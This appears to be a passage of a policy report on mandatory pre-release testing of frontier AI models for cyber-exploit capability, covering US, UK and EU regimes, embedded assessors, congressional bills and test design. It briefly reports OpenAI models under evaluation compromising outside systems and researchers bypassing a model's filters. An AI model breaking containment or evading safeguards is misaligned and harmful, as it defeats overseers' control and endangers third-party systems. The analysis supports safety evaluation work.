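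The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which assessed GLM-5.2, is the main US testing body. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a September order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", after which the centre's name changed. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads unclassified evaluations of cyber and other dangers under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

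An executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a separate, classified process. It required several agencies to build a secret benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence or clearance. BGR, a lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

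Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on companies' cooperation. It tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but no British law requires a company to hand over a model or lets the institute stop a release.

In late September, six companies signed a White House pledge that adds outside audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the pledge had no enforcement mechanism. Each company has since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. However, Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

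| Rule or body | Binding? | Test | Report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, with details in a voluntary code | To the AI Office | None fixed |
| California | Yes | The company's own choice | Public summary, and incidents to the state | None |
| New York | From January 2027 | The company's own choice | Similar to California | None |
| US executive order | No | Classified government benchmark | Shared with developers "as appropriate" | Up to 30 days before trusted partners |
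| CAISSI | No | By agreement | No general duty | None |
| AI Security Institute | No | By agreement | No general duty | None |
| White House pledge | No | Outside audit | To a committee of the company's board | None |

### How voluntary the American system is

The American system has been stricter than it appears in the table. In June the government forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The same month it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval "customer by customer", according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen the government restrict Anthropic. TechTarget questions whether the review is voluntary in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies or hope to.

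The agencies finished the framework by their August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House wouldn't disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Conner lists unanswered questions about which models the framework covers and whether participating companies may still share models with foreign governments. If they can't, Britain's institute could lose access to the American models it tests.

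There is good reason to keep only the test questions secret, because models may remember old flaws and a published benchmark would soon measure memory as well as skill. The government could still publish which kinds of model the framework covers, what score matters and what follows from that score without helping anyone prepare for the test. The present secrecy also favours large companies because open-source developers were largely left out of the framework's preview, as Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

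### Assessors inside the companies

Some of the most detailed outside scrutiny now comes from private groups. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. The company compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

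OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each working within an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Comparing METR's staff to bank examiners overstates their power, because examiners work for authorities with legal powers over the bank, while METR's staff can criticise a release but can't prevent it. The limits on publishing could also matter more for exploit tests than for most others. Readers need to know the harness, the budget and the choice of flaws to judge a result, and a company could reasonably regard some of those details as useful to attackers. Delay is also a problem, because a report that comes out after a release can't help customers or officials decide beforehand whether the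 release is wise.

There may also be too few assessors. METR appears on both companies' lists, and six companies are now looking for auditors under the White House pledge. A law requiring outside tests from every frontier developer would need many more people who can judge a kernel exploit.

### What Congress is considering

Proposals in Congress have become much stronger in six months. In June, a House bill would have required developers to report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). A July bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let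 Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell's principles for legislation, released in October, included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three current bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would not override stronger state laws.

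| Bill | Who would test | How release would work |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | A model needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but a power to block |

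SAFE would also require tests before a company uses a model internally. This matters for models like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff were using six weeks before its announcement. SAFE is still a discussion draft. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, but Trump was still opposing federal legislation in September.

### Releases that can't be undone

The case for testing before release is strongest for open-weight models. A closed lab can repair its safeguards after release, as The Next Web noted, but Z.ai can't do so for copies that other people already run.

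A company that hosts its model can withdraw access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This reduces the harm from a mistake, but anyone who had already used the model to build an exploit would still have the exploit.

One objection is that holding back a single set of weights achieves little if another developer publishes something similar a month later. The PaperCut attacker didn't need a frontier model. This is a fair objection to delaying models that are about as good as what people can already download, but it is weaker for a model that is far ahead, because attackers have no substitute.

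### Time for defenders

Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start, and the June order relies on the same reasoning. But the order's 30 days come before the partners get access. The government can use that time to study the model and protect its own systems, but the order sets no minimum period for the partners.

How much a delay helps also depends on the kind of flaw. It gives maintainers a chance to find unknown flaws before attackers do, though Anthropic's partners found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. N-days already have a patch, so a delay helps only if people use the time to install it. A month is enough for a well-run organisation to install its outstanding Windows updates, but it won't help the town council that has forgotten about its Larkfile server.

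Vendors publish new patches constantly. When a delay for testing ends, the model will be able to work on that week's advisories, whose patches nobody could have installed in advance. A single delay therefore can't close the patch gap. It can give organisations time to turn on automatic updates or take old servers offline, but only if somebody tells them why they need to hurry. A public report on the model's test results might help them more than another month of secret review.

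### Whether companies test hard enough

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that the only way to reduce the harm is through liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that drive unsafe decisions. Companies gain from releasing early, while other people suffer much of the harm from an attack. Duball also relays a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives had pressed for faster model testing and that the testing went ahead without appropriate security checks. This is good evidence of pressure to hurry, but it concerns the security of the testing and doesn't show that OpenAI understated what its models could do.

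Trump takes the opposite view. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and there is some support for this. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview although its own policy didn't require it to, and both Anthropic and OpenAI publish their models' high scores on exploit tests. Trump also said it was very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models, which is hard to reconcile with the 40 evaluations his own government's testing body had already completed.

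Those scores can also help a company, because a model that can build a Chrome exploit is impressive and security firms will pay for it. Companies are probably more tempted to test safeguards lightly, since a bad result there delays sales and has no advertising value. When researchers bypassed Fable 5's filters in June, Anthropic itself supplied the evidence that the bypass added nothing to attackers' abilities. A government that could require only one outside test would therefore do better to test the safeguards than to repeat the company's capability tests.

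### Tests that underestimate the model

Attackers can keep improving the harness after the test. DoGNAVY-Exploit nearly doubled GLM-5.2's score on *CVE-Bench* without descriptions, so a regulator who had tested the model in a simple loop would have based approval on a much weaker attacker than people could later build.

The EU's code tells signatories to test with the tools and effort that relevant attackers could bring, which covers harnesses that exist at the time but not later ones. A regulator could repeat the test whenever a much better harness appears and, if a hosted model's score jumps, require its provider to improve the filters. Repeating the test on an open-weight model would still warn defenders, but nobody could restrict or withdraw the released model, so the original threshold would have to leave a wide margin for better harnesses.

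Underestimation also seems smaller for the strongest models, which depend less on a harness. It is worst for models somewhat below the frontier, which include most open-weight models.

### Rules that arrive too late

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that advances in AI had "rendered obsolete" the legislative proposals in an earlier House report on the technology. Hashim and colleagues, who support the new bills, have a similar worry about SAFE, because most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. A law that named a particular test and passing score could easily be useless by the time it took effect. OpenAI, for example, retired *CVE-Bench* as too easy the year after it was published.

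Congress can avoid this by letting an agency choose the tests and change them. The June order already does so by leaving the threshold to the NSA's director. SAFE would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. But flexible powers are easier to misuse. In the Fable 5 order, the government acted on a narrow finding without giving its reasons. The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It knows a great deal about exploits, but because it breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, it has reasons to keep some of that knowledge to itself. Publishing the criteria in advance and giving companies a quick appeal would reduce these risks without fixing the test in law.

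### Foreign models

An American rule wouldn't stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.4 or DeepSeek from publishing its next model. If only American companies have to wait, attackers can use a Chinese model in the meantime. This argument is close to the White House's general case against strict regulation. The June order says that the United States leads because it refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

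Foreign models are currently several months behind, which weakens the argument against short delays. If the lag is four months, the low end of the estimates, and foreign developers don't slow down when American ones do, a 30-day government review would leave trusted partners about three months with a new model before attackers could download something similar. The 90-day review in the May draft would have left them about one month. A long review can therefore use up the head start it was meant to protect, and if the lag fell to a month or two, even 30 days might be too long.

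Governments have some power over foreign models too. The EU's Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, although it would be hard to enforce against somebody who only posts weights online. A government can also test a foreign model after its release. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI had assessed it by July. The assessment came too late to delay the release, but defenders could learn from it what capabilities attackers now had.

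### Defenders without access

Clem Delangue, who runs the open-model host Hugging Face, argued for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in a statement published by OpenAI (2026). Restricting a model leaves out people who need it, such as the volunteer maintainers whom Anil Madhavapeddy wanted Anthropic to include in Glasswing. The American trusted-partner programme doesn't yet look like a solution. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America, and the companies least able to defend themselves are unlikely to be able to lobby for a place.

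The order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. If these measures work, small organisations could benefit without running a frontier model themselves, which many couldn't do well.

Delangue's argument is also mainly about delay and restricted access. Mandatory testing and reporting would hold defenders up only for as long as the test takes, so the case for it is considerably stronger than the case for mandatory delay. A delay seems justified mainly for an open-weight model far more capable than those people can already download, or for a hosted model whose safeguards have failed.

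### The danger of testing

Testing has its own risks. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cyber evaluation compromised systems outside the company. OpenAI has since promised stronger containment and monitoring during evaluations.

A legal duty to test would mean more of these runs, and more organisations would hold capable models with their safeguards off. Any such law should therefore set standards for containing the model and protecting it from theft. Small evaluators might not be able to meet these standards. Government laboratories are better placed to do so, and CAISI's agreements already support testing in classified environments. Evaluators could also work at the developer's site, as SAFE proposes and as METR's staff already do at Anthropic. Fewer copies of the model would then leave the company, but the company being tested would be responsible for containing it.

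### What a useful test would specify

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new model would make N-days much more dangerous. It collects 40 security patches from the past month, too recent for the model to have memorised, and keeps the list secret. The regulator has to make six decisions before anyone runs the test.

1. The information the agent receives. It should get what an attacker would have, which is the advisory and the software from before and after the patch, but no input that triggers the flaw, since supplying one made the tasks in the kernel study much easier. Some extra runs without the patch would show how much of the danger comes from publishing it.
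2. The harness. A plain loop makes models easy to compare, and the best publicly available harness gives a better idea of what an attacker could do. The regulator needs both scores.
3. The budget. About $2,000 per attempt would match what each Windows exploit cost Mythos Preview. The report should show how success rises with spending. If it is still rising at the limit, as it was in the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, the score is only a minimum.
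4. The number of attempts. With five attempts per flaw, the regulator can report both the single-attempt rate and the share of flaws exploited at least once. Forty flaws would cost at most $400,000 per harness.
5. Whether safeguards are on or off. With them off, the test measures what the model can do, which is how OpenAI tests for maximum capability. With them on, it measures what a customer could get, provided that the testers try to get around them. For an open-weight model only the first score counts.
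6. The result that triggers action, and what the action is.

The hardest part of a testing rule is setting the threshold for restrictions. A regulator might set it at working exploits for a quarter of the patches tested, with the software's normal protections on. If a hosted model passed that threshold with its safeguards off, the company would have to check its customers' identities and filter their requests. If the model passed it with its safeguards on, the company would have to fix the safeguards before release. An open-weight developer whose model passed the threshold would have to hold back the weights for a set period while maintainers and other defenders used the model.

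Forty flaws may be too few for this test. If a model exploits 10 of them, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is about 14% to 40%, so the regulator can't be confident which side of the threshold the model is on. If it exploits 50 out of 200, the interval narrows to about 20% to 31%, but making five attempts at each flaw could cost $2 million. The rule should state in advance whether the regulator will compare the threshold with the score or with the upper end of the interval.

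A fixed threshold of 25% would also go out of date. Once a model that anyone can download reaches it, delaying another that scores 26% protects nobody. The regulator could instead compare each new model with the best open-weight model on the same patches, and delay it only if it is well ahead. But a series of open-weight releases, each slightly better than the last, could then all avoid a delay. To prevent that, the regulator could compare new models with the best open-weight model of a year earlier, though this would sometimes delay a model that adds little to what attackers already have.
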